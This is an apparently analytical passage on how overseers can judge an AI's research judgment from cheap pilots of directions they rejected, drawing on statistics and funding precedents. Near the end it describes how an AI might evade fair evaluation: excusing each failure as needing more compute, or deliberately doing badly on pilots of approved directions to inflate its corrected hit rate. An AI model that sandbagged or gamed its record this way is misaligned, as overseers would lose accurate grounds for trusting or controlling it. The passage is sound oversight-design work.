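How much this matters depends on how often the candidates' curves cross. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) collected curves that show how a learning method's performance changes with more data, mostly for older methods on tabular data. About 14% of the curves were irregular, for example because performance got worse with more data. The share was 1.5% for decision trees and 28% for a simple neural network. Successive halving almost always chose the best or second best of five methods whose curves rarely crossed, but it did so less often for five whose curves often crossed.

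One remedy is to judge candidates by their predicted final performance. *Successive Halving with Learning Curve Prediction via Latent Kronecker Gaussian Processes* (Lin, Mayoraz and colleagues, 2025) tested this on models that predict clicks on advertisements. A statistical model learned from complete training runs and predicted how each unfinished run would end. The predictions worked fairly well, but the complete runs they needed took a lot of compute.

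For the same compute, judging by current results and eliminating fewer candidates worked better. When the procedure ended with 32 or more finalists out of 256 instead of one, the best candidate was among them in all 100 trials. Predicting the trend might help overseers who already have complete records from earlier projects. However, the candidates in these trials were all variants of the same few models, and research directions probably differ more in how quickly they start to work.

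Another hedge is Hyperband, which runs several versions of successive halving side by side. Some start with many candidates on tiny budgets, and others start with fewer candidates on larger budgets. An AI could put its familiar directions in the versions with tiny budgets and its unusual ones, which may need more tuning, in the versions with larger budgets.

Successive halving has a further drawback when the results count towards an AI's record. It compares the directions with each other, so half of them drop out in the first round even if all of them beat the baseline. Overseers would have to record the dropped directions as "stopped" rather than "failed".

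A rule that compares each direction with the baseline avoids this. The AI could measure the gap at two sizes and get more compute if the gap shrinks by more than noise would explain. In the earlier example of two crossing curves, the new method was 10% worse than the baseline in the pilot and 5% worse with 100 times the compute. An ordinary pass mark would reject it both times, but this rule would give it more compute. Since a gap can shrink without ever closing, overseers would need to limit the number of extensions.

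### A precedent at the US National Science Foundation

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) gave human researchers something like an exploratory budget from 1990 to 2006, through a programme called Small Grants for Exploratory Research. When the programme launched, Pennisi's *New NSF Program Supports Exploratory Research* described the case of Richard Condit, a forest biologist at Princeton. The NSF had told Condit that he had a great idea for studying how trees in tropical forests are related, but had rejected his application because he couldn't prove that the approach would work.

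Under the new programme, NSF staff could approve small grants without outside review. Wagner and Alexander (2013) counted 4,972 awards, averaging about $54,000, in *Evaluating transformative research programmes*. When reviewers had declined a larger proposal, or staff expected them to, staff often suggested that the scientist build a small proposal around a promising part of it. This is close to piloting a rejected direction, although many of the grants went to ideas that no panel had seen.

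In a 2008 survey of more than 4,000 small-grant recipients, with an 80% response rate, two-thirds had used or planned to use the results of their first small grant in a regular proposal. Of those known to have submitted one, 73% had won funding, 18% had been turned down and 9% were still waiting. The success rate for ordinary NSF proposals was below about 25% in 2005.

The comparison is biased in the programme's favour because staff had already selected these researchers, and those with poor results presumably didn't apply again. There was also no control group of similar people without a small grant. The 73% therefore doesn't measure how many of the ideas were good, but it does show that a small grant often led to a full one, which is what a pilot for a rejected direction would need to do.

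Wagner and Alexander also found that more than 10% of the awards led to transformative results, whereas a National Academies report had suggested expecting about 3% of research projects to do so. They took the high rate partly as a sign of too much caution. Staff could spend up to 5% of their funds on such grants, but a 2001 review found that they had spent about 0.6%. An exploratory budget could also be spent too cautiously if overseers, wanting a good record, approve pilots only for the directions they had nearly accepted.

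Failure also had different consequences. Some recipients counted proving an idea infeasible as a contribution to knowledge. The small grant mainly gave people the evidence they needed to ask again. It wasn't the final test of the idea or designed to score their judgment.

### Predictions stated in advance

Before each pilot, the AI could write down how large an effect it expects, at what scale the effect should appear, and what result would count against the idea. For a new architecture, it might predict a loss 3% above the baseline's at 4 million parameters, 1% above at 34 million, and below the baseline's from about 100 million. It would commit to dropping the idea if the gap at 34 million were still 3%.

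A loss to the baseline at 4 million parameters would then not be evidence against the idea, because the AI had predicted it, but a gap of 3% at the larger size would be. Without the prediction, overseers might count the first result as a failure, or the AI might excuse the second by saying that the model was too small.

An AI can always say its idea will work at some larger scale, so its prediction has to include a result the pilot could observe. If the AI can't name one, no result from the pilot can count against the idea, and the compute is better used elsewhere.

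The overseers could write down a prediction too. If they rejected an optimizer because they expect its gains to vanish in large models, both sides may predict that it will succeed in a small one, in which case a small pilot can't settle their disagreement. They would learn more by testing at a size where the two predictions differ, or by measuring whether the gain shrinks from a smaller model to a larger one.

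Predictions about measurements are more useful than predictions about importance. Wagner and Alexander concluded that NSF staff couldn't rely on applicants to say whether their research might be transformative, partly because applicants often didn't recognise this in advance. Pass marks also need to be consistent across similar experiments, and in Kanke's study they weren't.

The AI could also name an established method whose advantage the pilot should be able to detect. At 130 million parameters, for example, a well-run comparison should find that Muon trains faster than AdamW. If the AI's experiment can't detect that known advantage, its failure to find one for a new method is only weak evidence against the new method. This check requires running one more method in each comparison.

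Advance predictions suit some research better than others. Wagner and Alexander note that researchers sometimes make important discoveries by chance, and a strict rule would count a pilot as a failure if it missed its target but found something else. Overseers could record such findings separately, without changing the verdict on the original prediction.

### Directions that cannot be shrunk

Some directions need a capable model from the start, which may be why reinforcement learning and in-context learning mostly failed in the weak-to-strong study. A pilot of an idea for improving answers to hard mathematics problems could fail for the same reason if its model can solve almost none of them.

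A poor fit to a power law suggests that a larger model might behave differently, so it may be a reason to distrust the pilot before rejecting the direction. When film genres made the smallest model tested by Chen and colleagues much worse, its results also stopped following a power law.

For these directions, the AI can start with an existing capable model and save compute by training it on less data. This saves less than shrinking the model too, because halving the data halves the compute, while halving both cuts it to a quarter. The shorter training can also give misleading results, as it did with the film genres.

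Sometimes the AI can test a condition that the idea depends on. For example, the weak-to-strong method needed Claude Sonnet 4 to have clear preferences between answers. Measuring those preferences requires only running the large model, which takes far less compute than training it. If the preferences were weak however the AI asked, that would be good evidence against using the method on that model. If no such condition exists and the budget is too small for a capable model, overseers should list the direction as untested.

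## What should overseers conclude from the results?

A failed pilot should usually lower the overseers' confidence in a direction only a little. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much. If p is the chance that a direction works before the pilot, its chance after a failure is

P(works | pilot fails) = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

With the earlier values (p = 0.30, s = 0.35 and f = 0.05), this comes to 0.195 / 0.860, so the failure lowers the chance that the direction is good from 30% to about 23%. If the same direction had failed with full funding, where s is 0.9, the chance would have dropped to about 4%. A success on the small budget is much stronger evidence than a failure. It raises the chance from 30% to 75%, because a good direction is seven times as likely to pass as a bad one.

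Suppose overseers fund any direction whose expected benefit exceeds its cost. At a 30% chance of success, a direction qualifies if success would be worth more than 3.3 times the cost of the full project. After a failed pilot, success would have to be worth more than 4.4 times the cost, and after a failed full project, more than 23 times. One failed pilot should therefore change the decision only for directions where success would be worth between 3.3 and 4.4 times the cost.

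About six independent failures of this kind would lower the chance that the direction works as much as one failure with full funding. But repeated pilots of one direction are rarely independent. If the model is too small to show the benefit, all six pilots fail for the same reason, and the last five add almost no evidence.

### Worked, failed or inconclusive

Overseers could record three verdicts instead of two. A pilot "worked" if it met its pass mark. It "failed" if it had a good chance of showing the improvement but didn't. For example, the AI tuned the method thoroughly, the experiment detected a known advantage, and the confidence interval ruled out any gain worth having. A pilot also failed if its result contradicted the AI's advance prediction. Any other pilot is "inconclusive".

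To see what the third verdict changes, suppose an AI runs pilots on 100 rejected directions, 30 of them good. Half of the pilots are adequate and pass 65% of good directions. The other half are so poorly tuned or noisy that they pass 5% of good directions, the same rate as for bad ones. The average sensitivity is 0.35, as before.

| | 50 adequate pilots | 50 inadequate pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | 11.5 | 2.5 |
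| Failures | 38.5 | 47.5 |
| Share of failures that are good directions | 14% | 30% |

The failures in the last column are not evidence against the directions tested, since 30% of those directions are good, the same share as before the pilots. If the record allows only two verdicts, these failures still count, and the recorded hit rate is 14%. The rate rises to 23% if overseers mark all 50 inadequate pilots inconclusive and exclude them.

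If overseers leave inadequate pilots out of the recorded hit rate, they have to leave out those that passed by luck as well as those that failed, so someone should judge whether each pilot was adequate without seeing its result. If the true hit rate were 5%, leaving out all the inadequate pilots would give a recorded rate of 8%, but leaving out only the inadequate pilots that failed would give 12%.

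Medical researchers have a similar category. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* keeps the "suspect" results of a breast cancer test separate, because ignoring them would bias estimates of the test's accuracy. Suspect results were 2.5 times as common in patients with cancer as in patients without it (a likelihood ratio of 2.5). An inconclusive pilot could also be weak evidence. For example, if the directions that are hardest to test are also less likely to work, an inconclusive result should slightly lower the overseers' confidence that the direction will work.

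Many pilots could be inconclusive, since half of the sound experiments that missed their targets in Kanke's study were uninformative. Overseers should therefore report how many pilots worked, how many failed and how many were inconclusive. A record of three successes, five failures and twelve inconclusive results is very different from one of three successes and seventeen failures, though both amount to three successes in 20 pilots.

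### Correcting the recorded hit rate

Overseers who know s and f can turn the formula for the recorded hit rate around and solve for the true one:

p = (h − f) / (s − f)

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator (1978). In the earlier example, it converts the recorded rate of 14% to (0.14 − 0.05) / (0.35 − 0.05) = 30%, which is the true rate.

The correction works on average, but it also magnifies chance variation. Three successes in 20 pilots, a recorded rate of 15%, give a corrected rate of 33%. The 95% confidence interval for the recorded rate runs from about 3% to 38%, and correcting both ends gives −6% and 110%. That range includes every possible hit rate, so the result doesn't rule any out.

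The interval is so wide because the formula divides by s − f, which is only 0.30 here. One more success in 20 pilots raises the recorded rate by 5 percentage points and the corrected rate by 17. The table shows what an AI with a true hit rate of 30% could expect:

| Successes in 20 pilots | Chance of this result | Corrected hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | −17% |
| 1 | 16% | 0% |
| 2 | 25% | 17% |
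| 3 | 24% | 33% |
| 4 | 17% | 50% |
| 5 | 9% | 67% |
| 6 or more | 5% | 83% or more |

About one time in five, this AI would appear from the corrected record to have no good ideas. To estimate its hit rate to within 10 percentage points, overseers would need about 510 pilots. They would need about 210 if the pilots had a sensitivity of 0.6, and about 110 with full funding.

Real surveys show the same widening. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (2020) re-examines an antibody survey in which 50 people, or 1.5%, tested positive. The ordinary 95% interval was 1.11% to 1.97%. One standard correction for test errors widened it to 0.20% to 3.50%, even though the survey had tested more than 3,000 people.

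Those calculations for pilots also assume that overseers know s and f exactly. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* examines four ways of calculating an interval for the corrected rate, three of which make the same assumption. Overseers who are unsure of s and f could try a range of values. For a recorded rate of 15%, the corrected rate is 33% if s is 0.35 and f is 0.05. It falls to 20% if f is 0.10 instead, and rises to 50% if f stays at 0.05 but s is 0.25. Edwards and colleagues recommend this kind of check when there are no data on the test's accuracy. They also think the lack of suitable data may be the biggest obstacle to using the correction.

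### Measuring how often pilots are right

Approved directions can supply some of the missing data, because overseers will eventually learn whether they work. Before each full project begins, the AI would run a pilot with the same budget and pass mark that a rejected direction gets. Once the projects end, overseers can estimate s as the share of successful projects that had passed their pilots, and f as the share of unsuccessful projects that had passed theirs.

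To learn how often pilots miss good ideas, overseers would have to continue each approved project whatever its pilot showed. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* illustrates why with a blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose result is above a threshold, so they learn little about how many men below it have cancer. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that researchers overestimate a test's sensitivity when they verify only the positive results. Similarly, if overseers cancelled every project that failed its pilot, they would never see a false negative, and the pilots would appear to catch every good idea.

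Overseers who don't want to wait could have the AI run pilots of finished projects. This only works if the AI doesn't already know how those projects turned out, which is hard to ensure when the results are in its training data.

The main difficulty is the small number of projects. Suppose 8 of 20 approved directions work, and 3 of those 8 had passed their pilots. Then the estimate of s is 38%, with a 95% interval from 9% to 76%. If 1 of the other 12 had also passed its pilot, the interval for f would run from almost zero to 38%. These intervals overlap, so we can't even conclude from the data that good directions pass more often than bad ones.

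More pilots of rejected directions wouldn't solve this. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the Rogan-Gladen correction to language models that grade other models' answers. Its formula for the uncertainty includes both the graded answers and the smaller sample that people have checked, and the uncertainty from the smaller sample remains however many answers the model grades. With the values of s and f used here, the formula implies that overseers would need about 190 approved directions that worked and 190 that didn't to estimate the AI's hit rate to within 10 points, even with unlimited pilots of its rejected directions.

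*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) shows how badly a tiny sample can fail. It used the correction to estimate how often language models recommend items that aren't in a catalogue. For a film catalogue, it estimated one of the error rates from only three examples, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

### Approved and rejected directions may differ

Even precise estimates of s from approved directions could be wrong for rejected ones. If overseers tend to reject unusual ideas, and unusual ideas are harder to tune, then s will be lower for rejected directions. If s is 0.50 for approved directions and 0.35 for rejected ones, using 0.50 to correct a recorded rate of 14% for rejected directions would raise it to 20%, which removes only part of the bias.

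The false-positive rate could differ too, if overseers reject many ideas whose gains vanish in larger models. If f were 0.10 for rejected directions instead of 0.05, the average recorded rate would be 17.5%, and the correction would give 42%, well above the true 30%.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studied this problem in language models that grade answers. In simulations with s − f at 0.3, the same as in the pilots here, using one model's error rates to correct another's score could make the comparison less accurate than leaving the scores uncorrected. In a test on biology questions, s − f for one grader was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. Borrowed error rates could even reverse the ranking on these questions, making the worse model appear better with confidence.

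Researchers often have to accept this risk. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured a language model's error rates on 164 pairs of review comments and used them to correct its judgments on 65,704 pairs. The study lists as a limitation its assumption that the error rates are the same across all pairs. An overseer who applies error rates from approved directions to rejected ones makes a bolder assumption, because overseers chose which directions went into each group.

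### Funding some rejected directions in full

A stronger remedy is to choose some rejected directions at random and fund them in full. This measures how rejected directions perform with full funding, without assuming that they resemble approved ones.

The random choice has to include directions that failed their pilots. In the running example, 14 of 100 rejected directions pass and 86 fail. The 14 passes include about 10 or 11 good directions, while the 86 failures include 19 or 20. If overseers fund only the successes, they can never find most of the good ideas. But if they fund a random few from each group, they can estimate the share that works in each and combine the two:

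0.14 × 75% + 0.86 × 23% = 30%

This also shows how accurate the pilots are on the AI's rejected ideas, so overseers could use the result to correct later records.

Lenders mostly try to avoid the expense by using reject inference, a set of techniques for estimating how rejected applicants would have repaid. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) explains that these techniques fill in the missing outcomes by giving more weight to some approved cases or by extending the pattern among approved cases to the rejected ones. A cruder version labels every rejected applicant as a bad risk.

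*Fighting Sampling Bias* concludes that reject inference is difficult and improves credit models only modestly. Reject inference would probably work even less well for research, because a lender has tens of thousands of past loans and thousands of facts about each applicant, while overseers might have 20 finished projects and a few notes on why they approved them.

Random approval can be expensive. In the same study, a lender approved 1,967 small loans at random, and 66% went bad, compared with 39% of its ordinary loans. That is about 530 more bad loans than it would have had from the same number of ordinary ones. The lender's usual screening can't explain the whole gap. It had accepted about 69% of its other applicants, so even if loans to every applicant it rejected had gone bad, the overall rate would have been about 58%. The random sample must have differed in some other way too.

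Each case costs much more in research. At $120,000 in computing per project, as in the Anthropic fellowship, testing ten randomly chosen directions would cost $1.2 million. If three of them worked, the 95% interval for the true hit rate would run from 7% to 65%. That range is still wide, but the ten projects would be more informative than 20 pilots. Estimating the rate to within 10 percentage points would take about 80 projects and nearly $10 million.

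Some randomly chosen directions will work, so part of the money spent on them isn't wasted. If the overseers' rejections are close to a coin toss, random directions will do about as well as approved ones, and the test will sacrifice almost no research results. It will sacrifice the most if the overseers were right to reject nearly everything. They would also have to leave out any direction they rejected as dangerous, so the test's findings would apply only to the remaining directions.

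### Evidence from research funding

The Health Research Council of New Zealand was the first major government funder to allocate some grants by lottery, according to *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu, Choy and colleagues, 2020). Overseers could run a similar lottery among rejected directions and track the results.

In 2009, a US economic stimulus package accidentally created a similar test. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) used some of the money to fund proposals that reviewers had rated well but that had fallen just below the cut-off. *Project Selection in NIH* (Park, Lee and Kim, 2014) compared these with proposals that had won ordinary funding. The near misses had 13.8% less citation impact per dollar and were 2.2 percentage points less likely to produce a paper among the most cited 5%, but they were no less likely to produce at least one paper.

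Near misses at one NIH institute offer a useful warning against comparing results without accounting for funding. Danthi, Wu and colleagues (2015), in *Citation impact of NHLBI R01 grants*, examined 165 grants that the institute funded only because of the stimulus and 458 ordinary ones. The typical stimulus grant received $1.03 million over three years, and the typical ordinary grant $1.87 million over almost five. By 2014, the stimulus grants had produced about 6.0 papers each and the ordinary grants about 8.5. The two groups had a similar citation impact per million dollars, but someone comparing only the paper totals would have concluded that the reviewers had picked the better projects.

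Dividing by cost worked there because even the smaller grants paid for a real project. It wouldn't help with a pilot too small to produce any result. The near misses were also the best of the unfunded proposals, so their results don't show how the rest would have done. *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* notes that testing a screening procedure requires either every case or a random sample from the whole range. The NIH had funded only 17.4% of the 39,337 applications in that study.

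### Cheaper ways to learn about rejected directions

Overseers can sometimes learn what happened to a rejected idea without funding it. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (Kamat, 2026) describes a way to track the prices of cryptocurrency tokens after an automated trading system has declined to buy them, which is possible because rejected tokens still have public market prices. The method is at an early stage. Under the main matching rule, only 49% of 2,997 rejections had a later price observation, and in October 2026 Kamat added a note that the data hadn't been collected on the schedule described in the paper.

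Journals offer a closer comparison, because authors can submit a rejected paper elsewhere. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* followed such papers and found that they received, on average, 40% as many citations as the median paper in the journal that eventually published them. This suggests that editors' rejections are informative about a paper's quality, though citations are a rough measure of it.

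Another laboratory may pursue a rejected research direction, so overseers could check each rejected idea after a year to see whether anyone has published a result. This check takes little effort but probably overstates how good the rejected ideas are, since other teams will choose the more promising ones and publish more of their successes than their failures.

Differences between overseers can also help. Chen and colleagues, in their work on selectively labelled data, point out that a case one decision-maker rejects might have been approved by another. Suppose a laboratory randomly assigns 100 proposals to each of two overseers. The strict overseer funds 40 and the lenient one funds 60. If 14 of the strict overseer's projects succeed and 20 of the lenient one's do, the 20 extra projects produced 6 extra successes, a hit rate of 30%. This assumes that the lenient overseer would also have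 funded everything the strict one did.

This needs no extra budget, and the low agreement between researchers in *TASTE* suggests that overseers would often disagree. But with so few projects the estimate would be very noisy, and the approvals would provide no evidence about ideas that every overseer rejects. Chen and colleagues also think the assumptions needed for an exact answer are generally too strong, so they calculate a range of possible answers.

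### Can "it needed more compute" excuse any failure?

The main objection to these allowances is that they could prevent an AI from ever being judged wrong. Almost any failed idea might have worked with a larger model, better settings or another month. Human researchers have long defended failed programmes this way, and an AI can write a persuasive defence of every failure in seconds. If overseers accept such defences, they will credit the AI for its successes without holding its failures against it, and could give it freedom it hasn't earned.

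The correction can make this worse because it magnifies lucky results. An AI with a true hit rate of only 5% has about a one-in-seven chance of getting at least three successes in 20 pilots, which would give it a corrected rate of 33% or more. The corrected rate also depends heavily on the assumed sensitivity, s, so whoever chooses s has a lot of control over the AI's score. If pilots actually catch 60% of good directions and the AI's true hit rate is 10%, its recorded rate will average 10.5%. Correcting this gives 18% if s is assumed to be 0.35, and 37% if s is assumed to be 0.20.

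If the overseers accept the excuse that a pilot was too weak to show anything, their estimate of the direction's chance of working returns to 30%, where it was before the pilot. They had already rejected the direction at 30%, so the excuse gives them no new reason to fund it. It only stops them from counting the result against the AI.

Having the AI fix its predictions in advance further limits its excuses. Overseers should also measure s once, from directions whose full-scale results they know, and use the same value for every pilot of the same kind. The AI then can't raise its estimate of how many good ideas the pilots miss after each disappointing result. An AI whose pilots are mostly inconclusive should have to design better ones or test fewer ideas.

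These rules don't fully answer the objection, because they give little protection when a direction can't be tested in a small model, when overseers have too few finished projects to measure s, or when rejected directions are much harder to test than approved ones. In those cases the AI might be right that it needed more compute, and nobody can check without using it. Overseers have the opposite temptation, to overestimate s, because a high estimate makes their rejections look better. Someone with no stake in the result should probably choose the value.

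The rules also don't work if the AI isn't acting in good faith. An AI that deliberately did badly on pilots of approved directions would lower the measured sensitivity and so raise its own corrected score. Carlsmith argues that the possibility of scheming calls for higher standards of evaluation. Overseers who suspect bad faith shouldn't let the AI run the pilots that measure sensitivity.

### The costs of each mistake

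If overseers underrate an AI's judgment, they lose the good ideas they reject. In AI safety research, the resulting delay could be dangerous. Carlsmith worries that AI labour could greatly speed up the development of more capable systems while safety work still depends on slow and scarce humans. Overseers who reject an AI's good safety ideas out of caution would make that outcome more likely.

If overseers overrate an AI's judgment, they waste compute on bad directions and may also weaken the checks that would have revealed the mistake, because an AI that sets more of the research agenda also influences which experiments people see. Underrating its judgment is usually easier to reverse, since overseers can return to a rejected idea later if they kept a record of it and still have time.

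Suppose overseers think an AI is equally likely to be a good judge, with a true hit rate of 30%, or a poor one, with a rate of 5%. Three successes in 20 pilots are about 1.2 times as likely from a good judge as from a poor one, which raises the probability that the AI is a good judge from 50% to 55%. If wrongly loosening control is ten times as bad as wrongly keeping it, the overseers should be at least 91% sure that the AI is a good judge before they loosen it, so three successes aren't enough.

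Five successes would raise the probability to 93%, but only if both AIs have the same false-positive rate. A poor judge that takes shortcuts could have a false-positive rate of 16%, as in the coin-flip task described earlier. Its recorded hit rate would then average 17%, higher than the 14% of an honest AI with far better ideas. If overseers instead fully funded 20 rejected directions chosen at random and six worked, that result would be about 31 times as likely from the good judge as from the poor one, assuming full-scale testing passes only 5% of bad directions.

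While the record is this uninformative, there is a good case for letting the overseers' decisions stand, even if the overseers are not better judges than the AI. If both are equally good at choosing directions, following the overseers loses no successful projects and keeps responsibility with people. It would lose many only if the AI were much better, and a large difference is the easiest kind to detect with a few well-funded tests.

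Overseers could give an AI a larger exploratory budget, or let it choose some projects itself, and the AI would still be deferring to them as long as they kept the power to stop the work. Carlsmith distinguishes automating research from handing it over, and points out that people could still evaluate the work of AIs that do research as well as top human experts. Any extra freedom should be limited to the kind of research the AI has been tested on. A good record in experiments with measurable results is weak evidence about its judgment on conceptual questions, where Carlsmith notes that people have to rely mainly on thinking the arguments through.

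Overseers can't justify reducing an AI's freedom with a record that wouldn't justify increasing it. For example, an AI with a true hit rate of 30% would get one success in 20 pilots about 16% of the time. Cutting the exploratory budget after that result would also make the next record even harder to interpret.
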